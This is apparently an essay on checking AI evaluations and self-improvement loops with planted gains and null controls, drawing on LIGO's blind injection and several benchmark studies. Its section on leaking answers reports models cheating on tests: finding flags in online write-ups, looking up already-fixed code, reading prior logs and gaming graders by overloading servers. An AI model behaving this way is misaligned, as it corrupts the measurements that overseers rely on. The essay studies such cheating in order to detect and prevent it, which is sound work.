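In September 2002, LIGO's analysis found all four hardware injections in 4,000 seconds of data and timed each to within 1/4096 of a second. The tests also showed that the rules for throwing out disturbances did not throw out real signals, and that software injections, which take less effort, were good enough for measuring how often the analysis finds a signal.

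Handing prepared outputs straight to the grader in an AI evaluation resembles a software injection. It gives good estimates of the grader's error rates but misses the harness faults described earlier, such as a setting that the software ignores. Catching those faults requires running the changed system itself in the harness.

### Checking a task before its release

In *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), Dong, Wang and colleagues test each of their tasks against most of these requirements. Their CEGame-Bench asks agents to build 50 complete computer games from design documents, and a hidden grader then plays each game with real input. Each document lets agents choose how to structure the code but requires the game to report its state, such as how many charges the player has left, so that one grader can follow differently built versions of the same game. Whoever writes the grader works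 only from the game's requirements, without seeing the finished example. Before release, each task's grader had to handle four kinds of game correctly.

| Game | What it checks | Condition for release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A high score is reachable | At least 90 of 100 points | 96.4 on average |
| Equivalent solution with a deliberately different structure | Other correct answers earn the same credit | Within 2.5 points of the reference | 2.0 points apart on average |
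| Untouched starter project | A project without a game in it earns little | At most 6 points | 4.1 on average |
| Four mutants, each a copy of the reference with one known fault | The grader notices the fault and penalises only what depends on it | All detected, with at most 2 points of change elsewhere | All 200 detected |

The equivalent solution serves as a planted null. It shows that two equally good games can score about 2 points apart, so a loop that gains 2 points on a single game may have built the game differently without making it better. Some of that gap may be grading noise, since repeated gradings of the same game differed by up to 1.8 points.

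The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dong and colleagues rewrote every task that missed a threshold, so all released tasks were bound to pass. The mutants also have serious faults, such as code that does not compile or progress that disappears when the player quits, so we can't tell from them how the grader handles small faults.

There is also some doubt about whether the agents under test could match the reference solutions. Engineers working with coding agents took 6 to 14 hours to build each one, while the agents under test get one hour. Only 16% of the agents' games could be played to the end. Dong and colleagues point out that about nine in ten runs finished before the limit, so lack of time is not the main explanation.

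### How answers leak

In ARIA's early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. The runs were therefore no longer independent, and the score no longer measured discovery. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating in a moral sense, because old logs are useful evidence for anyone trying to solve the problem. They now run each attempt in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without access to earlier runs.

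Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, also use "cheating" neutrally, for any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

CAISI found both when it searched its old evaluation logs. GPT-5 downloaded an online write-up of a hacking challenge, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the match. OpenAI's o3, which had to fix a bug in a software library, looked up the library's current version, where the bug was already fixed. In one Cybench task, agents could open a configuration file that contained the solution, so blocking the internet would not have stopped every leak.

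These cases were rare. According to Hamin and Edelman, solution contamination produced at least 0.3% of the logged results on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming reached 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to exploit a particular software weakness but sometimes overloaded the server instead. The models in those logs date from 2025 or earlier. An improvement loop can make a rare leak common. If one version of the agent finds the answer file by chance, the loop keeps that version because of its higher score and builds later versions from it.

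One way to look for leaks is to run a task that nobody can solve honestly. According to CAISI's *Background* to its findings, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Tian and colleagues ran a similar check by withholding the document with the house rules, and their agent never passed in 75 attempts.

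If the agent never passes, that is stronger evidence against a leak when it has made more attempts. If the agent passes with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of no pass in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 4% for 75 attempts. For a single task with five attempts, the limit is 45%, so the check could easily miss a leak that affects only one task.

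Evaluators can also block access to the answers before a run. Li and colleagues moved the answer keys and the original models off the machine while their agents ran, and afterwards searched the transcripts for broken rules. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends deleting version histories and other files that reveal solutions, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and stating the rules clearly in the task. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. It also has language models review the transcripts, and found that the models recognise illegitimate solutions more reliably when they can compare them with the intended one. Giving them the intended solution adds a risk, because each copy is another file that can leak.

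Two of these measures are hard to use with improvement loops. A loop needs some memory of its earlier attempts, so the evaluator can't simply delete the logs. In their materials test, Rowstron and Chadha let agents pass on general strategies but filtered out exact values. A new planted answer for each round would also help. Cutting off the internet changes how the task runs through the evaluation, which matters for programs that depend on the web, such as those that review literature. An invented fact that appears nowhere online avoids that problem.

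### Memorised answers and generated problems

A model may also have seen the answer during training. Huang and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the names of a formula's inputs and output and asking for the formula. They counted a formula as memorised if at least three of five attempts matched it. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were memorised by all 14 models and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised the most, at 44.1%. Because models can recall published formulas, Huang and colleagues include new terms in the hidden laws of their simulators and give only half credit for reproducing the published formula.

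Dong and colleagues adapted 33 of their 50 games from open-source projects, but renamed them and changed their constants. They then asked the models to reproduce file names and constants without seeing the project, and their answers were no better than chance.

Generating a new problem for every run prevents a model from memorising particular answers, as long as the seed stays secret. Bentham and Srikumar have published their code, and each project's number is its seed, so an agent with internet access that recognised a project could in principle regenerate it along with the answers.

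Bentham and Srikumar warn that their method may still produce regularities that future models could exploit. For instance, every independent numerical variable in their projects follows one of nine standard distributions. A model trained on thousands of these projects could learn this pattern, which would not hold in real data. Testing on projects generated from fresh seeds would not expose the problem, because they would have the same regularities.

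Rowstron and Chadha worry that a test world built with help from language models may favour language models. Qwen3 4B Instruct, which invented all the projects in InfiniteScienceGym, answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly. This is slightly reassuring, but a small model could have an advantage on its own material and still do badly.

### LIGO's secret envelope

People can spoil a test too if they know the answer, or even that there is one. In *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration describes how it dealt with this during a joint observing run with the European Virgo detector that ended in October 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave. The analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. There might be one, several or none, and the record of what had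 been added would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors and more weakly in Virgo. The scientists on duty recognised the rising "chirp" of two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog. They knew it could be a fake, but they treated it as real and asked partners with telescopes to photograph that part of the sky.

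The teams then spent months checking the signal. The first estimate of the chance that noise had produced it was "much less than 1%". The teams later agreed that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They found no plausible instrumental fault that could affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient.

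On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, with another 100 watching by video, and learned that the Big Dog was a fake.

The exercise tested parts of the process that ordinary injections could not, above all whether hundreds of scientists would check a surprising result thoroughly and agree on it. They could not assume it was a drill, because the envelope might have been empty. But one strong signal was little help in estimating how often the teams would find weak ones, so they needed many software injections for that.

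The signal described in the envelope unexpectedly differed from the one the analysts had found. The analysis had pointed to two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the colleagues who planted the signal had meant to simulate a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours, the teams traced the discrepancy to two bugs in old injection software. An outdated model of the wave made the signal look like two black holes, and a sign error for one detector changed its apparent direction. When the analysts accounted for the bugs, they easily recovered the intended values.

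A program that compared the analysis with the envelope would have marked both points wrong, although the analysts had correctly described the signal in their data. An answer key therefore has to be checked against the finished task, because it may describe what somebody meant to plant rather than what was actually planted. The most direct check is to run a known solution through the task, as Dong and colleagues do with their reference games and Li and colleagues do with their own repairs. If that solution doesn't score close to full marks, either the task or the key is wrong.

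Even a late, seemingly harmless change to a task can make its answer key wrong. Bentham and Srikumar used language models to reword their computer-written questions more naturally. Of the 50 questions they inspected from their best paraphraser, 96% kept their meaning, but a perfect system could lose marks on the other two. With another paraphraser, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 27.8%, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from harder wording and how much from changed meaning.

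When a capable system disagrees with the answer key, it is worth checking the key before recording an error. But someone who checks only the disagreements will correct only the mistakes that lowered the system's score, which will bias the score upwards. A fair check also includes a sample of the answers that matched the key.

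## How hard should the planted task be?

Suppose an evaluator plants one improvement that makes a coding agent 20 points better, and the evaluation detects the gain. This shows that the evaluation can detect some improvements, but few changes to a working system add 20 points. If the agent's real improvements add about 2 points each, the evaluation may pass this test and still miss nearly all of them.

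The evaluator can adjust both the difficulty of the items and the size of the planted gain. Each needs separate attention, because a large gain can go undetected if every version already solves the items, and noise can hide a small gain even on ideal items.

### Items the system solves about half the time

Educational testing has a standard model for this. It places a system's ability *θ* and an item's difficulty *b* on the same scale, and the chance that the system solves the item is

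*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

In a logistic model, a system solves an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. If its success rate is *p*, a small rise *d* in ability raises that rate by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* is 0.2, the success rate rises by 5 points on an item the system solves half the time, but by only about 1 point on an item it solves 95% of the time.

Easy items also produce less noise, because a single pass-or-fail attempt has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This only partly makes up for the smaller gain. The number of trials an evaluation needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gain:

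*p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)*d*]² = 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²]

| Success rate before the change | Rise in success rate for *d* = 0.2 | Trials per version for 80% power | Compared with 50% items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1,240 | 1 |
| 80% | 3.2 points | 1,930 | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 6,500 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 31,200 | 25 times |

The table assumes that the two versions make independent attempts. Very hard items are just as wasteful, since an item the system solves 1% of the time also needs about 25 times as many trials.

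Items of equal difficulty can differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the model with a second number for each item, its discrimination *a*. The information an item gives about ability is then *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), so at the same *p*, an item with half the discrimination gives a quarter as much information. The paper reports that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Its method picks the next item that gives the most information about the system under test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this gave less noisy and more valid results than a random selection fifty times as large.

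The best items change as a system improves. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run, the most informative items were very easy ones at the start and very difficult ones at the end. Likewise, in an improvement loop, planted items that the first version solves half the time may be nearly useless after a month of successful changes, so the set needs harder items in reserve.

A set of items with an average score of 50% can still be poor at detecting small improvements. The system might solve half the items every time and never solve the other half, and then a small improvement would change the results on hardly any of them. The evaluator has to run each item several times to check for this.

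The logistic model also assumes that a better system improves on all items, most on those near its level. A real improvement can instead cover a narrow band of difficulty that falls between two items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves that, with enough repetition, a test can detect any improvement whose band is wider than the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items. Of the 25 benchmarks in the study, eight had a gap of at least 10% of the whole difficulty range. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, had a gap of 16.5%, so even a test with more than a hundred items can have a large gap.

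To fill such gaps, the study uses a language model to rewrite existing items, then measures the difficulty of the new versions by giving them to models of known ability. It repeats this until a version's difficulty is near the middle of the gap, and human experts then check that version. Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the benchmark's three largest gaps by 21 to 39%.

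Agents that design tasks without human guidance tend to make them too easy. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build sets of ten tasks for testing other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the set the agent designed by itself. On sets about replies to peer reviewers, it scored 83.1 when a human gave the designing agent a one-sentence goal, and 65.9 when a human wrote a detailed specification and chose the sources. If all the tasks in a set were equally difficult, detecting the same small difference in the log-odds of success would take about 13 times as many trials at a 98% success rate as at 50%, but only about 1.1 times as many at 66%.

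As a guard against broken tasks, Li and colleagues accepted a set only if the agent's own reference solution scored at least 0.9.

### A ladder of planted gains

An evaluator can plant gains of several sizes by applying one large improvement to different fractions of the tasks. Suppose the literature-review program has a step that checks citations, and this step raised the share of acceptable reviews from 50% to 70% in a large hand-checked study. Compared with never using the step, using it on a random 10% of tasks then raises the share by 2 percentage points, and using it on a random 30% raises it by 6. For a gain of zero, the evaluator compares the program without the step against itself. Epidemiologists similarly inject effects of known size into health data.

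The evaluator runs the whole evaluation on each version many times and counts how often the statistical rule indicates a gain. The results in this table are invented. The last column is calculated by treating a gain of the given size and no gain as equally likely before the run.

| Planted gain | Share of tasks with the step | Runs that report a gain, out of 100 | Chance of a real gain of this size after a flat score |
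|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 6 | – |
| 2 points | 10% | 19 | 46% |
| 4 points | 20% | 47 | 36% |
| 6 points | 30% | 76 | 20% |
| 8 points | 40% | 93 | 7% |
| 20 points | 100% | 100 | about 3% at most |

Plotting the third column against the first gives the *detection curve*. It starts at the false-alarm rate, here 6%. The minimum detectable effect is where the curve crosses 80%, between the rungs at 6 and 8 points. A straight line between them crosses at

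6 + 2 × (80 − 76)/(93 − 76) ≈ 6.5 points.

This evaluation detects every 20-point gain but misses four out of five 2-point gains. A team that tested it only on 20-point gains would trust a flat score completely, even though a flat score is almost no evidence against a 2-point gain.

Both rates are approximate. Six false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, and 76 detections with a true rate between about 67% and 84%. Extra runs help most at zero, where false alarms are measured, and around the point where the detection rate crosses 80%.

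The shape of the curve can also point to a fault. If 20 of the 100 runs with no planted gain reported one, the rule would be underestimating the noise. If the curve levelled off at 80% even for large gains, the evaluation would be missing one improvement in five for some reason other than noise, such as a harness that sometimes runs the old version.

The invented example takes 600 runs, which is too many for an expensive agent. It costs less to grade several outputs per item from the program with the step and without it, save the grades, and simulate the runs from them. Each simulated run draws a fresh sample of items, using grades from the program with the step for the planted share and grades from the program without it for the rest. The evaluator still needs a few real runs to catch harness faults.

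Even if an evaluation's scores track the amount of planted error, the smallest amount tested may be too large. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) tested a model judge that rates how well the tasks in a customer-service benchmark fit their answer keys. When 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the tasks were given the wrong key, the judge's average rating fell at every step. But each benchmark had about 100 tasks, so even the 20% level damaged about 20 of them. A developer who wants to know whether the judge would notice two or three bad tasks would need to test smaller percentages.

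### An audit of walking robots

Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, used planted signals to check an evaluation whose real result was close to zero. Li simulated a four-legged robot with a fixed walking program. Engineers often add a second, learned program that adjusts the robot's speed to the situation. To test whether this matching saves mechanical work, Li compared it with a random mix of the same speeds in the same proportions, which rules out savings that come only from walking slowly more often.

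The simulator replayed 480 situations from the same starting state at 75%, 90% and 100% of the normal speed. Someone who knew the outcomes in advance could have saved 5.2% of the work. The learned program saved only 0.55% compared with the random mix. Either its inputs contained little useful information, or the method was too weak to find what was there.

Li then edited the recorded outcomes. For the *visible* signal, the speed that used less work depended on which side of the robot the target was on. The program has the target's position, so it could learn this rule. For the *hidden* signal, Li picked the better speed at random in each situation and gave the program no information about the choice. The savings existed, but no program could learn to find them, so the hidden signal works as a planted null.

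| Planted visible saving | Measured gain | 95% interval | Lower limit above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered data) | 0.55% | 0.14 to 1.03% | No |
| 2% | 0.53% | 0.17 to 0.87% | No |
| 5% | 1.26% | 0.75 to 1.78% | No |
| 9% | 2.32% | 1.67 to 2.98% | Yes |
| 10% | 2.61% | 1.85 to 3.30% | Yes |

When the planted saving was 5% or more, the measured gain was about a quarter of it. A planted saving of 2% produced no detectable gain, so the audit would have missed any other advantage of that kind and size in the robot's real data.

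Li planted ten hidden signals, each with a 5% saving, and used them to help set the threshold. A false finding was any case where the lower limit of the interval exceeded the threshold. A threshold of 0.25% gave three false findings, 0.5% gave two, and 1% gave none. Li kept 1%, though "not as a universal constant", and advises recalibrating for every new use.

By the same rule, the audit misses the visible 5% signal, whose lower limit is 0.75%, and detects the 9% signal. No size in between was tested. Each visible signal went through the audit only once, so the results are single measurements with error bars, not detection rates. Finding no false positives in ten tries is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 26%. The count of false positives at the lower thresholds may be too high, because the hidden signals were added to data that perhaps contained a small real gain.

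Li acknowledges other limits. The data came from only ten independent groups of runs, and the intervals leave out variation from retraining the program. These tests also did not check whether the learned program beat the best single fixed command, which was a second requirement.

A later audit used twenty groups per condition, retrained the program 200 times and could reach three verdicts. "Go" requires the lower limits of both gains to exceed 1% and the program to break few of the rules on time and success. "No-Go" requires an upper limit below 1%, or clearly too many broken rules. Anything else is "Abstain", so a noisy result doesn't count as evidence that the program is useless. Two of the four real conditions ended in No-Go and two in Abstain. To check that the procedure could return Go, Li ran all of it on synthetic data with a planted benefit of 20%, and it did. But the gains measured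 in the real conditions were all below 1.4%, and a control with a 20% benefit can't show whether the procedure would return Go for a real gain of 3%.

### Choosing tasks that respond

Evaluators can also raise sensitivity by picking tasks on which improvements are likely to show. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for loops in which a language model rewrites an agent's scaffold, which the paper calls its harness, while the model inside the agent stays the same.

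Huang and colleagues first had four language models improve a simple scaffold on a separate set of tasks, and kept 12 varied scaffolds. They ran each of the 12 on 2,329 candidate tasks. A task's sensitivity is the correlation between its scores and the scaffolds' average scores on all the other tasks, so a task ranks high if better scaffolds do better on it. They removed 397 tasks with zero or negative sensitivity, sorted the rest by difficulty, and took the most sensitive from each level, adding back a few slightly negative tasks to fill quotas. This left 160 tasks for the loop to use and 448 for the final test. A correlation over 12 scaffolds is a rough measure. A task with no real connection to scaffold quality would typically have a sensitivity about 0.3 above or below zero by chance, so some of the chosen tasks were probably selected by luck.

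All nine models in the main experiment improved the starting scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the highest overall score.

| Type of task | Starting scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold | Scaffolds built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and hard questions | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

The scaffolds built by people are a rough positive control. They beat the starting scaffold by 5.5 points on office work, so those tasks can detect a gain of at least that size, and the small gains there are probably not just due to an insensitive test. However, Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In one loop, three copies of the same code served as an accidental frozen control, and their scores differed by up to 2.2 points on the 160 tasks. That spread is a reason to ignore the half-point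 difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 16.6-point gain.

Several loops stopped improving early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached its best score, 46.5, in the third of 15 rounds and finished at 42.6. Qwen3.6-27B peaked at 49.7 in round 10, dismissed a later drop as noise without rerunning the better version, and submitted one that had scored 45.4. Kimi K2.7 Code peaked at 45.9 in round 13, tried seven more changes without success, and returned to its best version. All these scores are far from the ceiling. A peak is partly luck, but drops of about 4 points are larger than the 2.2-point spread between identical copies, so some of the later changes probably lowered the scores. Two other models did better with twice the time and twice as many rounds, which also suggests that the tasks left room for measurable improvement.

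### Do responsive tasks flatter the evaluation?

One objection to keeping only responsive tasks is that an evaluator will see large gains and then expect them elsewhere. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give reason to take this seriously. They had three models improve a scaffold on part of Terminal-Bench and tested the results on 34 other tasks from the same benchmark. The average score was 63.2 both before and after. They then tested models on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which they chose partly because success there depends heavily on the scaffold. When the models could rewrite their scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

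The two experiments differ in more than their tasks. In the games, the models adapted the scaffold to each game separately and did not have to produce one that worked on new games. Wang and colleagues think the Terminal-Bench loops overfitted to their training tasks, but they also suggest that scaffolds may make little difference on this benchmark, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. The flat result doesn't show which explanation is right. If two versions differ on a tenth of the 34 tasks, they differ on only three or four. Even if the new version did better on all of them, the gain would not be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. Averaging two runs of three models helps, but not enough to detect a 2-point gain reliably.

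Evo-Bench has a subtler form of the problem. Three of the four models that made the 12 scaffolds used to choose its tasks also took part in the main experiment, and they finished first, second and third. They may be the best at this work, but the selection also favoured tasks that respond to the kinds of scaffold these models build. We can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

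Responsive tasks are still the right choice for a positive control, which tests whether the evaluation can detect anything, but the detection rate measured on them does not apply to a different mix of tasks. If a change adds 8 points on a quarter of the real tasks and nothing on the rest, it adds 2 points overall. Someone who calibrated only on the responsive quarter would expect the 93% detection rate from the invented table, but the rate for an evaluation on all the tasks is 19%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the gain on the real mix and use the curve to find the detection rate for a gain of that size. For Evo-Bench, running the starting and final scaffolds on a random sample of all 2,329 candidates would provide that estimate.

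## What does an improvement loop report when nothing can improve?

An evaluation that misses real gains produces a flat score. The opposite fault is a score that rises although the system has not improved. A loop that tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score is very prone to this, because every score is partly luck, and when the versions are equally good the loop keeps the luckiest.

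Chen and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in a simple case. A loop scores the starting system and then a series of proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. No proposal is truly better or worse than the starting system. The scoring errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

The current version always has the highest score so far, so the loop accepts a proposal only if it sets a new record. The first proposal is the better of two scores with a chance of 1/2, the next is the best of three with a chance of 1/3, and so on. With *N* proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

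1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1),

which is 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. The chance that the loop rejects all 99 is only 1%, because the starting system would need the highest of 100 scores.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value. Suppose the evaluation has 100 items and every version is right 60% of the time. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, so the loop reports an average gain of 12.3 points. On fresh items, the top-scoring version would still average 60%.

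| Worthless proposals | Accepted on average | Reported gain, independent errors | Reported gain if any two versions differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 15.9 points | 7.2 points |

The last column is closer to most real loops, whose versions are all tested on the same items and answer many of them alike. With independent errors, two versions that are each right 60% of the time would differ on 48% of the items. If they differ on only 10%, most of their random error is shared and cancels when their scores are compared. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. If all versions answer every item alike, the loop accepts nothing.

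A significance test does not help unless it accounts for the search. In both columns, the average gain from 99 proposals is 1.77 standard errors of the difference between two versions, which exceeds the 1.645 needed to pass a one-sided 5% test.

The spurious rise also looks like real progress. The first nine of the 99 proposals account for nearly half of the expected acceptances and about 60% of the expected gain, so the curve climbs quickly and then levels off, as it would if the loop had found the easy improvements first.

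Real loops can also report more than the table predicts. Each new version starts from the current one, so it can keep most of that version's lucky answers and add some of its own. If the loop shows the agent its mistakes on the selection set, the agent can fix those items without getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not an upper limit.

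### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops that were free to find real improvements. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The model started with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round it received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new instructions. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called *greedy acceptance*.

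Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 held-out items. The mistakes they showed the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without giving the model more information.

They fixed their hypotheses and tests in a written plan 13 minutes before the first run. The analysis script came ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. They disclose this and several other departures from the plan, and none seems large enough to explain the main result. When the selection set had 16 items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

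Their model of the selection step explains why the number of items matters so much. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true quality of the four rewrites and *e* the standard deviation of the chance error in each score. On average, the share of the winner's measured lead over the group average that is real is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose *s* is 5 points and *e* is 7.9 points, which is plausible for 16 items. The best of four rewrites then scores about 9.6 points above the average of the four, but only 2.8 of those points are real. With 256 items, *e* falls to 2 points and the lead shrinks to 5.5 points, of which 4.8 are real. Using the larger set therefore exaggerates the lead less and leads to better choices of rewrite. In the experiments with 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real.

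Rewrites after the first lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task, and most did not help. Many of these loops were therefore unintentionally close to the null case. Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two existing programs that improve prompts automatically, GEPA and MIPROv2. The table shows average gains with 16 selection items.

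| Loop | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 12.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B from an already good instruction, TREC | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B from an already good instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |

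In the last row, the selection score overstates the gain, but the real gain is still large. The selection score alone would not have distinguished this loop from the others, where almost nothing improved. Each row averages only four to eight runs, so held-out changes of a point or two may be chance.

A stricter acceptance rule seems like the obvious remedy, but none of the three that Hu and Tang tested in whole runs gave better final systems than greedy acceptance:

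- An exact significance test at the 5% level rejected too many real improvements. On TREC with 16 items, its loops ended 7.4 points below the greedy ones for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger. With so few items, a rewrite has to fix at least five and break none to pass.
- A rule that chose the best rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, which could be chance.
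- A rule that discounted each measured gain according to how rewrites had performed in pilot runs ended 2.1 points below, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1. An average benefit of even one point is therefore unlikely in these settings.

One possible reason is that a greedy loop becomes stricter as it runs. The loop chose its current version partly because of a lucky score, so a new version without the same luck has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang found signs of this but did not isolate the cause.

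They found a better fix for the exaggerated gain than for the choice of versions. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop never used takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, so they recommend a few hundred items for gains that small.

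The study covers only written instructions, fairly small models and tasks with fixed answers. Scores vary more by chance for agents that work through many steps, so the selection effect should be greater for these agents if the real differences between versions are no larger than in the study.

### Four ways to plant a null

Held-out items show how much of one loop's gain is real. On an unverifiable task, nobody can score held-out items reliably either, so the evaluator needs another way to estimate how much gain the loop would report if nothing improved. A planted null provides that estimate, and the four common kinds each remove something different from the loop.

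| Planted null | What the evaluator does | What a rise in the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system (frozen control) | Enters copies of the same system as new versions | Randomness in the system's outputs, the harness and the grader |
| Shuffled feedback | Gives the loop feedback that belongs to other items | Everything except the information in the feedback |
| Placebo edits | Replaces the agent's proposals with random edits | Trial and selection without the agent's judgement |
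| Proposals that cannot help | Limits the loop to edits that have no effect on quality | The selection effect alone |

An **unchanged system** is the easiest null to build, and the audit *Phantom Gains* used a frozen model this way. But if the system and grader always give the same output for the same input, all copies get the same score and the loop accepts none of them. A real loop might still accept spurious gains, because its edits change which items the system happens to get right.

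**Shuffled feedback.** Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a loop in which a language model writes tests to catch faulty solutions to programming problems (*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*). After each round, the model received a list of which faulty solutions each of its test inputs had caught. In the placebo version, the list had the same length and the same number of catches, but the pairings of inputs and faulty solutions were shuffled at random.

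The accurate feedback helped little, if at all, and most of the change in score came from other parts of the loop. On 114 tasks, the difference between real and placebo feedback was 0.13 points for one model and −0.50 for the other. On another 138 tasks, the differences were 1.99 and 0.28 points. The 95% interval for the 1.99-point difference ran from 0.08 to 3.88, but the difference disappeared when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable tests. They had decided in advance to count differences within 2 points as equivalent, but the evidence did not settle whether the effect was that small for either model.

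*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) lists what those other parts can be: a longer prompt, a different format, an instruction to try again, or another chance to produce a good answer. A good placebo keeps all of them. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), the placebo either removes the information about the error or replaces it with the error from a different task. For training, the study's placebo is a small set of additional model weights trained on mismatched errors.

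A loop with shuffled feedback can still improve, because a capable model may propose good changes without knowing what went wrong. If its score rises, the evaluator can't conclude the rise is spurious without scoring the result on held-out items. The evaluator can use this null to test whether the feedback contributed anything.

Shuffling the feedback also misses faults that benefit both versions of the loop. Liang and colleagues found one in a simpler procedure, which made small mechanical changes to the model's test inputs and kept the tests that caught the largest number of faulty programs. The procedure gained 10.6 to 13.4 points when scored against a single program assumed to be correct, but between −1.5 and 2.2 points when other accepted programs checked the same tests. Many inputs broke the problem's rules, so even correct programs disagreed on them. Shuffling would not have exposed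 this, because the placebo loop would have been scored against the same single program.

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) gave a language model control over a program that predicts laboratory results, including the choice of what to measure next. Compared with random edits, which served as a placebo, full control did not detectably improve how well the predictions ranked the candidates. The language model won on 20 of 36 laboratory tests, about what chance would give. But when the measurements were picked at random, its edits to the predictor beat making no edits on 31 of 36 tests, a benefit hidden by the null result for the whole loop.

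Random edits can help. If one in fifty does, a loop that tries hundreds will find several. This control therefore tests whether the agent does better than random search, which may also have made real progress.

For the literature-review program, the evaluator could let the agent change only a meaningless reference number at the top of the instructions. Each new number may change the wording of the reviews, and so their grades, but there is no reason to expect better reviews. The loop otherwise runs as usual, with the same number of versions, the same grader and the same acceptance rule.

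Suppose an evaluator runs 19 null loops, whose edits cannot improve the outputs, and the real loop's score rises more than any of theirs. If the real loop also had no improvement to find, it would have had a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. This comparison needs no formula for the noise and no assumption about how the errors are correlated, but the null edits must disturb the outputs about as much as real edits do. If the null edit is a reference number that changes only two sentences per review, the null loops will understate how much an agent that rewrites the whole prompt can gain by chance.

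### The null must go through the selection too

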